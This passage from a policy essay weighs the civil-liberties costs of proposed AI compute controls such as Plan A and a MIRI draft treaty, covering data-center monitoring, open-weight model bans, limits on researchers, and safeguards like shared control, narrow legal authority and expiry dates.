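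Plan A offers some zero data retention, meaning the AI company keeps no record of a conversation. But consumers could use at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide with this protection, or one for every 80,000 people. Another 100 million could run with a probabilistic version, which presumably keeps some conversations at random. Up to 100 billion would have no such protection. According to the critique, the plan has elaborate arrangements to keep both countries in the deal but none to make them respect this privacy rule, so either government could drop the rule without disturbing the rest of the deal.

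People could avoid the monitors by running an open-weight model, which anybody can download, on their own computer. Plan A would ban training new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander considers the ban a real loss of freedom, though he notes that nobody would search people's computers for older models.

One of Plan A's authors replied beneath the critique that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with much more private computing. The author also argued that the alternatives would be worse for privacy, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. Another reader was unconvinced, arguing that governments that could choose between Plan A and the same plan without its privacy rules would always prefer the version that gave them more power.

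Alexander points out that AI companies already monitor conversations. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about a user whose account the company banned, and the company's leaders decided not to. The user went on to kill eight people in Canada in February 2026. People may have less privacy now than they think, but a company's review of an account its software has flagged is much more limited than a government's permanent access to everyone's conversations.

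A narrow training ban would not need that access. Inspectors would have to know how much training a site did, not what its customers asked, and most designs for checking declared sites are meant to keep customers' data from inspectors. The strongest privacy objection to Plan A is therefore an objection to regulating far more than training. It would apply to a narrow ban only if inspectors had to start with crude methods, or if repeated false alarms gave them reasons to look at the data.

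### Rules for researchers

The MIRI draft would track researchers and forbid some publications, whereas Plan A would require companies to publish their research so that outsiders could check it and build comparable models. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project announcement, one reader called Plan A's approach a serious gap, because somebody might publish a method so efficient that chip controls no longer mattered. The reader wanted to confine advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances. One of the plan's authors replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but was open to the idea if it had enough political support.

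*If Anyone Builds It* estimates, from the staff of the top companies, that only hundreds or a few thousand people can improve AI algorithms. Watching that many people would not make a country a surveillance state in the usual sense, but they would lose much more freedom than a data center owner who fills in a form. Everyone who wanted to read their work would also lose some freedom. A narrow ban requires none of these restrictions at first, and governments would need to reconsider them only if better methods started to undermine the ban.

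### Whether uncontrolled AI is the greater threat to freedom

Supporters of chip controls argue that freedom is also in danger without them. Scher and colleagues expect a private company, perhaps together with government agencies, to build superintelligence with little public oversight. If its owners could control it, perhaps one to ten people would have more economic and military power than anyone has ever had. Scher and colleagues therefore consider misuse of the monitoring they propose the smaller danger. A halt would also give countries time to decide who should control such a system.

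Alexander makes a similar case. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. But he admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power, such as the ban on open-weight models, and leave out the parts that spread it.

Whether a chip registry is worth the government power it adds depends on how soon one expects superintelligence and whether one thinks competition will keep AI companies in check. People who expect superintelligence within a few years regard the registry as a small sacrifice to avoid a dictatorship run by a handful of executives. Those who think it is far off, or that competing companies will restrain each other, see a definite increase in government power in exchange for protection from something that may never happen. Past arms treaties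 offer little evidence for either view.

The two dangers could also combine, because a government that could halt everyone else's chips would be well placed to build superintelligence alone. MIRI's argument may therefore justify some monitoring, but it does not justify more than the ban requires.

People who agree about the risks can still disagree about when to act. Alexander expects governments to wait until 2028 or 2029, when the danger should be clearer, and sees this as a protection against needless controls. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that acting later would restrict personal freedom more, because smaller groups of chips would be dangerous by then. Bostrom adds that a well-intentioned system built in calm times might prevent a riskier one built in a panic. Waiting makes needless monitoring less likely, but it also makes any monitoring that proves necessary more likely to be harsh.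 A registry of only the largest data centers would be a reasonable compromise, since it would intrude on few people and save time later.

### Whether the safeguards would work

Scher and colleagues suggest limiting abuse through control by several countries, narrow legal authority and transparency. Expiry dates are another obvious safeguard, but all these measures have weaknesses.

Shared control protects governments from each other more than it protects their citizens. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both receive everything the inspectors learned, so adding a second government would only let another government see the data. Shared control would help privacy only if both governments had to agree before anyone could look. Bostrom describes a system of this kind, in which several independent parties must give permission and each official sees only the information a decision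 requires. He sees no fundamental technical barrier but does not claim that it would work in practice. The independent parties would also need to include courts or elected legislatures, because two governments might agree to read everyone's data.

Either country could use Plan A's off-switch without the other's consent. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no fixed procedure for settling disputes before a country does so. At one point in the scenario, the American president and Xi Jinping yell at each other until they reach a bargain. Supporters call the plan's verification "trustless", meaning that neither side has to rely on the other's honesty. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that both sides would still have to trust the original declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and each other's promises not to spy.

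Narrow legal authority can grow wider through interpretation. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the US Congress let investigators demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. A secret court then accepted that all of a phone company's call records were relevant. The public learned this from a leak in 2013, and two years later a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized this bulk collection.

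Technical limits are harder to reinterpret. If a sealed processor reports only whether a data center passed, a later government has no old customer records to search. To collect such records, it would have to install different equipment, which the operators would probably notice. The best protection against misuse is therefore to collect very little, though that depends on hardware that isn't ready yet.

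Published rules would let outsiders see what inspectors were allowed to do, and Plan A's public database would show the size of each training run. But publication alone may not bring much scrutiny. Alexander says he tries to follow the subject, yet he hadn't heard of the January 2026 chip rules at the time, even though they were public. An independent reviewer with access to inspection records would be more useful, especially one required to report each year how many lawful sites inspectors had entered and how often they had asked for code or customer data.

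Expiry dates give a program's opponents regular chances to end it, but don't guarantee that they will succeed. The law behind the phone program was originally due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept extending it until 2020. The 2015 deadline did help push Congress to end the bulk collection.

Neither main proposal has a firm end date, so both leave room for the permanent pause that critics fear. Scher and colleagues would lift their restrictions once certain conditions were met, such as a several-year record of solving safety problems. Under Plan A, the pause could continue indefinitely if those problems remained unsolved, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

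Ending a ban suddenly could be dangerous too. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that Plan A would pause software progress from about 2030 while global computing power grew roughly a hundredfold by 2033. If the deal then collapsed, a developer with the same share of the world's chips as before could do a year of training at the pre-pause rate in under four days. A narrow ban would create a similar risk if it let companies keep adding chips.

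Governments could reduce this risk by having the powers that affect the most people expire first. They might delete records about lawful customers after a few months and let the authority to search small businesses lapse every year unless legislators renewed it. They could keep the register of large data centers for as long as the ban lasted.
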